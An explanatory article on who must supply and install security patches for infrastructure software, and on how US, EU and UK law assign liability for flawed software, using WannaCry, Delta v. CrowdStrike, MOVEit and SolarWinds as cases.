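# Software liability and the duty to patch critical infrastructure

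## What are security patches, and who has to do what for one to work?

A security patch is a change to software that removes or blocks a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. For a patch to protect a system, the vendor (the company that makes and supplies the software) must write and release it, and the operator (the organisation that runs the software) must install it. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are deciding how far to compel each of them to do so. The debate over who should pay when a flaw does harm is older.

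Both questions matter most for infrastructure software, the programs on which power, water, telecoms, hospitals and government depend. Industrial control systems run physical machinery. In a waterworks, for example, they let staff open valves and start pumps from a screen. Network equipment carries calls and data, and its software includes Cisco's BroadWorks, which telephone companies use to run calling services. Operating systems such as Microsoft Windows run the other programs on a computer, and are used in hospital scanners as well as office computers. Open-source components are pieces of code that anyone may use for free, and programmers build them into larger products. One of them, Log4j, records what a program does, and a serious flaw in it became public in 2021. Many organisations may not have known they were running it, according to *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review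 of why organisations do and do not install patches.

### From discovery to installation

Software flaws are usually fixed through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the details become public once the patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

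The finder of a flaw may be one of the vendor's own engineers, an outside researcher, a spy agency or a criminal. A criminal will use the flaw, and if that happens before the vendor has released a patch, the flaw is a zero-day. A spy agency may keep it for later. Even a well-meaning researcher may do nothing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) lists some reasons: the finder is busy, the code belongs to someone else, or the product has reached end of life, the date after which its vendor issues no more patches.

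Even if a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor, the vendor may not be ready to handle the report. CERT/CC often deals with small or young firms that have no security response team. It also deals with established engineering firms that are strong on physical safety but have connected their products to networks without developing the security skills they need. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends that vendors keep a channel for reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them, and reply within about two or three business days. It also recommends a written promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, because some have faced threats for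 such work. A researcher who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA.

Operators have little influence at this stage, except as buyers. In *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, WaterISAC suggests that water utilities check how their control system suppliers accept and disclose vulnerability reports.

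Next the vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch, while everyone who knows keeps quiet. Secrecy gives the vendor time, but somebody else may find the same flaw, and a secret shared by many people tends to leak. Nurse cites REvil, a criminal group that reportedly exploited a flaw in a product made by the software company Kaseya while Kaseya was still working on the patch. Some vendors would also delay indefinitely if they could. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* therefore sets a limit of 45 days from the first report, after which CERT/CC publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Publicity is the only sanction here, and there is some evidence that it works. In an early study that Nurse reviews, vendors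 released patches faster when they and the public learned of a flaw at the same time, though Nurse warns that the evidence is dated.

When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory and the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. CISA sponsors the CVE programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Authorised organisations assign the numbers. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, these include vendors, open-source projects and research groups.

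Some vendors include the repair in a routine update without announcing it. CISA advises against these silent fixes because operators are far less likely to install an update when they do not know that it repairs a security flaw. However, attackers also read public notices. Nurse cites research finding that attackers exploited a quarter of high-risk CVE-numbered flaws on the day of publication.

No operator can treat every CVE number as urgent. According to O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, there were more than 67,000 new ones by mid-September 2026, 96,000 are forecast for the year, and AI-assisted research is driving the rise. The quality of the records is also a problem. In September, CISA published a plan to improve them, but Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports scepticism among experts, partly because the plan does not cover software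 identifiers, the labels that help an operator match a record to the products it owns.

CISA also keeps a far shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and there is a clear remedy. For a product past end of life, the remedy may be to take it off the network. A published demonstration that an exploit would work does not count as evidence of attack. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Not all of these flaws are new. Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026) shows that a Linux flaw with a 2022 CVE number was added only in June 2026.

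The operator is responsible for installing the patch. Its staff have to know which machines run the product, test the patch, find a time when the system can be offline, install the patch and check that it worked. Nurse lists reasons why this does not happen: too few people, too much manual work, unreliable tools, a belief that nobody will attack, and fear of bad patches. That fear has some basis, since a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages in 2024. According to CERT/CC, repairing many embedded devices may require new firmware or even physical replacement.

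The resulting gap is large. The security company Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says that 26% of KEV flaws were fully remediated in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) describes a recent case in which CISA gave federal agencies until 24 November to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting and the vendors had already patched.

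### WannaCry

On Friday 12 May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry, a program that locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. It could spread from machine to machine by itself because it used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017) recounts that the code that exploited this flaw, EternalBlue, came from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, about two months earlier.

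The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost, and at least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of physical harm to patients.

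Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available for them. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it. But NHS Digital had no power to make them do so, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had carried out on-site security assessments at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

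About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released patches to ordinary customers. Some copies were inside equipment such as MRI scanners, which trusts could not update themselves. They depended on the equipment makers, whose support was often poor, according to NHS England and NHS Digital. On the day of the attack, Microsoft made a patch for XP and two other old versions available to everyone, a step that Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) describes as "highly unusual". Until then, these versions had been in what Microsoft calls "custom support only". Microsoft was evidently able to supply the patch, but that does not settle whether it owed one to a hospital still running an operating system from 2001.

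These two groups of machines correspond to two legal duties. A duty to supply is a vendor's legal obligation to produce patches and make them available. A duty to install is an operator's legal obligation to apply available patches or block the flaw in another way. A duty to supply would have done nothing for the Windows 7 machines, because Microsoft had already supplied the patch. A duty to install alone would not have given the XP machines a patch, but operators could still have protected them. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have guarded even unpatched organisations, and that trusts could have isolated XP equipment from the rest of the network, although this would have meant some manual work. One company can also both supply patches and depend on another company for them, as the scanners show. A scanner maker depends on Microsoft for Windows patches,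 and the hospital depends on the scanner maker.

### Contract, liability and regulation

The law can impose either duty, or shift the cost of a failure, in three ways.

Contracts are the first place to look for a duty to patch. A support agreement may promise patches until a certain date, and an operator's customers or insurers may require it to install them promptly. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and a patient whose scan the hospital cancelled has no agreement with Microsoft. Software licences also commonly disclaim or cap the vendor's liability for losses.

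Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders one party to compensate another. In negligence, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured party has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Suppose a hospital had sued Microsoft over its Windows 7 machines. In a negligence case, Microsoft would have pointed to the March patch, and the court would have had to consider whether it was reasonable for the hospital to go two months without installing it. Under strict liability, Microsoft's diligence would have mattered much less. The parties would have argued over whether Windows was defective, and whether the defect, the hospital's delay or the attackers' crime caused the loss. In the United States, the economic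 loss rule could also block such a claim, because it generally bars claims outside contract for purely financial loss.

Regulation sets obligations in advance, and a regulator can enforce them before anyone is hurt. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires suppliers to maintain a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. For operators, CISA (2026) issued a directive in June on how US federal agencies must rank flaws and how quickly they must deal with them. Regulation and liability can overlap. The credit-reporting company Equifax failed to install a patch in 2017, and the breach that followed affected 147 million consumers and ended in a $700 million settlement. Nurse recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission later cited that settlement when it warned companies to deal with the Log4j flaw.

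| | Duty to supply (vendor) | Duty to install (operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A support agreement promises patches until a set date | A customer or insurer demands prompt patching |
| Liability after harm | The vendor compensates those whom a defective or carelessly made product has harmed | The operator compensates those harmed because it left a known flaw open |
| Regulation before harm | A statute requires patches for a minimum period | A regulator sets deadlines for closing known flaws |

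People have disagreed for decades about how much of this burden vendors should carry. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr, 2024) traces the argument's revival to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023. Supporters of liability and compulsory patching argue that the vendor wrote the code, is usually the only one who can fix it, and will spend too little on security as long as its customers bear the losses. They add that infrastructure stays in service much longer than most vendors support their products. Opponents answer that no one can write complex software without flaws, that criminals do the damage, and that operators often leave good patches uninstalled. They also expect heavier duties to raise prices, to burden small firms and volunteer open-source maintainers most, and to keep obsolete systems running when their owners ought to replace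 them. Both sides now cite AI, which finds flaws faster than people did.

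## Can customers in the United States recover losses from the maker of flawed software?

American customers can sue the maker of flawed software, but they rarely recover more than a small part of what they lost. A claim has to get past the licence, the legal meaning of "product", a rule against suing over purely financial loss, the difficulty of holding a vendor liable for a criminal's act, and, in federal court, the requirement that the plaintiff has suffered a real injury. Each obstacle has exceptions, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose their claims to fit them.

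### Licence terms

Customers can usually recover little from the maker of flawed software because they have agreed to a licence that limits its liability. Courts commonly treat packaged software as goods and apply Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that almost every state has adopted. Article 2 gives the buyer an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but lets the seller disclaim it in conspicuous wording or by selling the goods "as is". The seller may also limit the buyer's remedy to a repair or refund and exclude consequential losses, such as income lost while systems are down. Software licences typically do all of this and cap any remaining liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year.

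Courts will enforce such terms even when the vendor knew about the flaw. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2000, a building contractor used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already sent a corrected version to some other customers, but the court held the contractor to the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

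Courts do not always enforce a licence's limits on the vendor's liability. They can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, though commercial buyers seldom persuade them to. They can also set aside a repair-or-refund clause that has failed in its purpose, for example because the vendor promised repairs and never delivered them. Many states also bar companies from using a contract to escape liability for fraud, deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence (extreme carelessness).

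A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a higher liability cap. Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, writes that infrastructure operators seem to have little power over the makers of the devices they use, or little incentive to exercise it. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy similarly criticized vendors that use their market position to disclaim liability. Around the turn of the century, the software industry also sought statutory protection through the Y2K Act and the model licensing law UCITA, but ordinary contract law already gave it most of what it needed.

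These contract terms do not bind outsiders, such as residents who fall ill after an attacker takes over their waterworks. Their claims, and those of customers trying to avoid a liability cap, depend on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

### Is software a product?

Strict liability would help a plaintiff most, but it applies only to products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many American courts follow, defines a product as tangible personal property, though other things can count if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Software inside a physical object is usually easy to fit under this definition, because if the code in a car's brakes or a pump's controller fails, the car or the pump is defective.

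Software on its own is harder to classify, because a court may see it as a service or as information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers fell seriously ill after relying on a reference book. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one. Some judges have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's death proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, but only to the extent that the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

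That case involved a death. Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so a utility that has lost only money gains little by persuading a court that software is a product.

### The economic loss rule

The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which companies that had chartered several oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines malfunctioned. The US Supreme Court rejected the tort claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that tort law exists to keep people and their property safe, while contracts should cover a product's failure to perform, since buyer and seller can agree on who bears that risk and set the price accordingly. *East River* was a maritime case, but state courts apply versions of the same rule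 outside maritime law.

The economic loss rule can produce results that look arbitrary for software. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker shut down a water utility's billing system for a month. The utility loses revenue and pays consultants, and the rule will usually limit it to claims under its contract with the vendor. If the attacker instead uses the same flaw to run pumps dry until they burn out, the utility can sue in tort for the damage to the pumps, because another company made them and they count as other property. Courts disagree about whether wiped data and computers that will not start count as property damage.

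The exceptions to the rule also vary by state. They often cover fraud and breaches of a duty that exists independently of any contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let hospital employees sue their employer for negligence over stolen personal data, even though their losses were purely financial, because the employer had a duty to take care of the data it had collected from them. This exception helps people whose data an operator has lost more than it helps an operator suing its vendor, because the operator and vendor usually have a detailed contract, and a court will be inclined to hold them to it.

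### Causation and standing

When a criminal did the damage, the plaintiff has to prove that the criminal got in through the vendor's flaw and not through a stolen password or another product. A small utility that keeps few records of activity on its network may be unable to prove this.

The vendor can also argue that the crime, not the flaw, was the legal cause of the loss. But courts generally hold that a foreseeable crime does not excuse a careless defendant, and a security flaw is dangerous because somebody may attack it.

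The customer's own conduct is a bigger obstacle to recovery. If the customer did not install a patch that the vendor had released two months before the attack, as Microsoft had before WannaCry, a jury can reduce the damages by the customer's share of the fault. In many states, the customer recovers nothing if its share is at least half or, depending on the state, more than half. Some states, including Georgia, also let the jury assign a share of the fault to the criminal, whom the customer will probably never find or collect from.

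To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that the court can remedy. A utility that has paid for repairs easily meets this test. People whose data has been stolen but not yet misused have more trouble, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone does not give a plaintiff standing to seek damages.

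### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing several of these rules in a suit against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so an error in it can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed more than eight million machines. CrowdStrike found that the update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of input when the program had supplied only 20. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, $5.4 billion.

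Delta suffered more than other airlines. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* describes five days of disruption and 7,000 cancelled flights. According to 2LT, the disruption affected 1.4 million passengers, and Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. Other airlines recovered faster, so CrowdStrike can argue that Delta was responsible for part of its own loss. ASIS International notes that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both criticised Delta's handling of the incident and its refusal of their help.

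Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices. It sought both compensation and punitive damages. The case is unusual because CrowdStrike's own update crashed the computers, with no criminal involved. Delta therefore does not have to explain why a vendor should pay for someone else's attack.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike proceed. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), her ruling on gross negligence relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update "on one computer before its deployment". Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care, and testing an update on one computer is about the least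 care a software company could take. Ellerbe also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted the company did something "horribly wrong".

The judge also allowed Delta's claim of computer trespass. Prosecutors and companies normally use computer trespass law against hackers, but Delta argues that a vendor can also trespass. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accuses CrowdStrike of installing the update without the airline's knowledge or consent, and without releasing it in stages.

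Press accounts differ on how much of Delta's fraud case against CrowdStrike survived. The Star, in a Reuters-style summary that many outlets ran, reports that Delta may still argue that CrowdStrike fraudulently promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into its computers. Jones, in The Register, reports that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. Both accounts can be true if she dismissed only part of the fraud case. But Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the fraud, product liability and deceptive practices claims altogether.

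The contract's cap on damages will probably matter more than any of this. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expects the courts either to reject Delta's claims or to limit them to single-digit millions of dollars. Even at the top of that range, Delta would recover less than 2% of the $500 million it says it lost. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so that claim is especially valuable to Delta. If the airline proves only ordinary negligence, the cap will likely apply.

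The May 2025 ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that the plaintiff could not succeed. Transportation Today describes this standard as even more permissive than the federal one. The ruling appears to be the latest substantive one in the case, and it left open whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, whether the cap applies, and how much of the loss Delta could have avoided.

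Delta's passengers have done worse against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in June that a federal court in Texas had dismissed their class action because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. Another judge ruled that Delta must face a class action from passengers who say it wrongly refused them full refunds. Delta may therefore have to pay its passengers even if it recovers nothing from CrowdStrike.

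### The MOVEit litigation

The MOVEit cases concern a program, made by Progress Software, that organisations use to send large files. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a zero-day in the program to steal personal data from Progress's customers. Progress released a patch within days, but by then Cl0p had already stolen data from many victims.

The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary input and the program runs them. Dempsey points out that developers have techniques that eliminate this whole class of flaw. That should help plaintiffs show that Progress was careless, though they still have to show what Progress should have done in this product.

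People whose data Cl0p stole sued Progress and more than 100 organisations that had used MOVEit or held the data, and the federal courts gathered the cases before Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts. The defendants first challenged the plaintiffs' standing in a joint motion, which Burroughs rejected. According to Cohen Milstein (2024), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, she concluded that most of the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged harm. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) reports that in February 2026 she dismissed the suits filed before 15 August 2023, the day Cl0p disclosed the data, because plaintiffs who sued before then could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach.

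Progress Software (2026) told investors that, in rulings in July 2025 and January 2026, the court had dismissed 23 of the 33 claims against it in the test cases, in whole or in part, leaving ten untouched. People who never had a contract with Progress can therefore keep trying to prove that it wronged them, although the licence and the economic loss rule would suggest otherwise. But the rulings concerned what the plaintiffs had alleged, and when Progress made its filing, no court had found that it had breached a duty to them. The company did not expect the litigation to end before mid-2027.

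The next stage is class certification, in which the judge decides whether one case can proceed on behalf of many victims. A suit over an earlier breach of another file-transfer product suggests that plaintiffs may recover little even if they win certification. According to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*, a federal judge in California limited the classes suing the vendor Accellion to nominal damages, a token sum, and refused to expand the classes when the plaintiffs brought in a new damages expert.

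So far, the money in the MOVEit cases has come largely from companies other than the software's maker. Law360's *IN RE*, a running record of the litigation, lists a $2.4 million settlement by a Nebraska bank in March 2026 and a $2.5 million settlement by Bank of America and the accounting firm EY in April. The April settlement covers nearly 200,000 people, which is roughly $12.50 each before legal fees.

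Few of Progress's customers have tried to recover such costs from it. In its filing, Progress mentions one cross-claim by a customer and one suit by an insurer seeking to recover expenses it had paid for a customer. Licence terms may explain the small number, although some customers may be waiting to see how the main case goes. They may also be unsure how much they could collect. Progress had $15 million of cyber insurance when the attack happened, and only about $1.1 million of it was left by the end of May 2026.

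Suppliers of related services face similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) describes a March ruling that lets students and teachers sue Movate, a support provider for the school-records company PowerSchool, for negligence over a breach that exposed the data of nearly 50 million people. In a separate order, the judge also allowed claims by one group of school districts to proceed. The districts are the closer parallel to a utility because they are organisations that depended on someone else's system.

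### Government buyers and the Federal Trade Commission

Vendors have paid more readily when the customer was the government. The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and the government can recover three times its loss plus penalties. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%. In software cases, the theory is that a vendor that hides serious flaws or misstates its compliance with security standards has charged the government for something it did not deliver. The plaintiff does not need to prove that anyone exploited the flaw or that an attack caused a loss.

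In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million to the federal government and a group of states to settle claims over its Video Surveillance Manager, a program for running security cameras. A whistleblower who worked for one of Cisco's partners in Denmark had told the company in 2008 that an attacker could use flaws in the program to take control of the cameras and reach the wider network. The complaint alleged that Cisco kept selling the program to government agencies for years without fixing it or warning them. The settlement was the first known under the False Claims Act over the security of a product.

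Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, settled with the Justice Department for $9.8 million in July 2025. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them, and falsely claimed that the software met recognised security standards. The department argued that the claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred. A former Illumina manager had brought the case and received $1.9 million. Neither settlement included a finding of liability, and neither sum is large for companies of that size.

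Most utilities cannot use the federal False Claims Act to recover their own losses, because it protects federal money. But many states have similar laws, and some cover local governments. A city that owns its waterworks might therefore have a claim against a vendor that lied about security, while an investor-owned utility in the same state would not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act for consumers generally. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the FTC has applied it to vendors that promised security and did not provide it. Its 2013 settlement with the phone maker HTC required the company to develop and release patches for vulnerabilities in millions of devices, which came close to creating a duty to supply patches in that case. In 2016 the FTC settled with ASUS after alleging that the company's routers often showed their software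 as up to date when a newer and safer version existed. Both orders also required regular outside assessments of the company's security for 20 years.

FTC orders change what a vendor does in future, but they seldom compensate anyone. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the power it had mostly used to win refunds in court. In 2017, a federal judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against the router maker D-Link because the FTC had alleged only that security flaws put customers at risk, not that anyone had been harmed. D-Link settled the remaining claims about its advertising in 2019, agreeing to a software security programme but paying nothing. The FTC's powers are also a poor fit for infrastructure, since its security cases have mostly concerned consumer products and services.

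### SolarWinds and securities law

Investors can sue separately under securities law, and for a time the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seemed ready to use that law to police software security. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in Orion updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Several federal departments were among the victims. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weaknesses they knew of.

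In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website was fraudulent because it described strong password and access controls that the company lacked. But he rejected the argument that a law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims with prejudice, which means it cannot bring them again. SolarWinds and Brown paid the SEC nothing, though SolarWinds had earlier settled a shareholder class action for $26 million.

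That $26 million went to people who had bought shares, not to the customers who had to rebuild their networks. Securities claims depend on whether a company misled investors and how far the share price fell as a result. A vendor that sells badly flawed software and says so in its filings does not violate securities law, and a vendor with no public investors faces little risk of a claim. The law may encourage companies to publish less about their security, because the surviving claim against SolarWinds rested on a page it had written to reassure customers.

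### What a utility could recover

Suppose a water utility pays $200,000 a year for control software, and an attacker uses a flaw in it to shut the system down. The shutdown costs the utility $10 million in lost revenue and the expense of restoring service, but nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged. If the licence caps liability at a year's fees, the most the utility can expect from the vendor is $200,000, or 2% of its loss, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than that.

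The utility's chances of doing better depend heavily on why the flaw was still open. If the vendor had released a patch and the utility had not installed it, the utility would probably get nothing, because the vendor had done what it promised and a jury would blame the utility for at least part of the loss. If the product had reached end of life, the vendor would point out that its promise of support had expired. If the flaw was a zero-day unknown to the vendor, the utility could at best argue ordinary negligence, to which the cap usually applies.

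The utility's case is strongest if the vendor knew of a serious flaw and could have fixed it, but neither fixed it nor warned anyone. The utility could then allege gross negligence or fraud to try to get past the liability cap, as Delta is doing. But Delta can afford years of litigation over $500 million, while a small utility with a $10 million loss might well accept a modest settlement.

The utility would turn first to its own cyber insurance, if it had any. The insurer could then pursue the vendor, but it would generally have only the utility's rights, subject to the same cap. If the attacker had wrecked pumps or poisoned residents, the economic loss rule would no longer bar claims for that harm, and no licence would limit the residents' claims against the vendor. The residents would probably sue the utility as well.

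## How do European and British law treat software as a defective product?

Under European Union law, software is a product, and its maker is strictly liable for certain kinds of harm if it is defective. American courts still argue over whether software is a product. The EU rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. It compensates people, not organisations, so it does little for a utility that has lost money. The equivalent British law dates from 1987 and covers physical goods. An official review has proposed extending it to software, but Parliament has not yet changed it.

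### What counts as a product

The EU's 1985 directive covered "movables", and lawyers disputed whether that included a program with no physical form. The new directive explicitly names software, along with electricity and raw materials. It covers a program whether the customer installs it from a disc, downloads it or uses it over the internet. However, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book or bare source code. A US appeals court drew a similar line in *Winter*, the case about a mushroom guide.

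Software inside a larger product is a component, and both its maker and the maker of the finished product can be liable. If a flaw in Windows made a hospital scanner injure a patient, the patient could claim the full amount from either Microsoft or the scanner's maker. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

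The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish code in a public repository are not liable for it. The exemption does not apply when a supplier charges for the software, or takes users' personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product is liable if the code makes that product defective. Under these rules, a vendor whose product contained Log4j could not have avoided liability by blaming the volunteers who maintained it.

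### When a vulnerability is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the claimant expected. The test concerns safety rather than how well the product works, so a billing program whose only fault is that it adds up wrongly is not defective in this sense.

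Under the recitals of the EU directive, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, for example when the product does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Not every vulnerability will qualify, and courts will have to decide how serious a flaw the public must tolerate, using the directive's list of factors, which includes no threshold. They should expect more of a life-sustaining medical device than of most products. Releasing a patch does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is sensible because vendors would otherwise have a reason to fix flaws silently or not at all.

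Several defences that help vendors in the United States are weaker under European and British law. A licence cannot limit or exclude the vendor's liability to an injured person. The vendor also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal who exploited the flaw, whereas a jury in Georgia could assign that criminal a share of the fault.

The vendor has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. It does not matter whether the vendor itself knew of the defect. This "development risk" defence would probably fail for a zero-day of a familiar type, such as the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, but it might succeed for a flaw that depended on a wholly new method of attack.

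### Missing security updates

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence unless the defect comes from software, or a lack of updates needed for safety, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company, as most vendors of connected products can.

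The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, according to its recitals. A vendor may stop issuing patches, but it then risks having to compensate people harmed by the unpatched product. The obligation to provide patches comes from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

The directive sets no date after which a vendor may safely end support. A vendor may still be able to supply patches years after support ends, as Microsoft was for Windows XP. A court can consider a product's expected lifespan when deciding how much safety people may expect, which would help the vendor of a very old product. But a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that support has ended may not be enough to avoid liability.

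The right to compensation under the directive generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Routine updates do not restart this period, but a substantial modification does. A resident injured by a flaw in a 15-year-old pump controller would therefore usually have no claim under the directive.

Under the directive, a vendor should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the product's owner did not install it. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install the update.

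The law is less clear when the owner and the injured person are different. Suppose an attack like WannaCry injures a patient because a hospital has left Windows unpatched for two months. The patient could argue that Windows was defective from the day it was sold, and that the hospital's delay was the omission of a third party, which does not reduce Microsoft's liability. Microsoft would answer that it supplied the patch and could not make the hospital install it. Both arguments have support in the text, and courts have yet to rule on them.

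### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few householders could do this without seeing the vendor's records, and many European legal systems give claimants little access to an opponent's documents. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The vendor can request evidence from the claimant on similar terms.

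A vendor may have to compile existing information into a new document that the court can understand. The Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes beyond Belgium's existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm also warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so a vendor may have to hand over its legal department's emails about a flaw.

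The court must presume that a product was defective if the vendor withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Union's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A security update that crashes every computer it reaches, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, may be the closest software equivalent.

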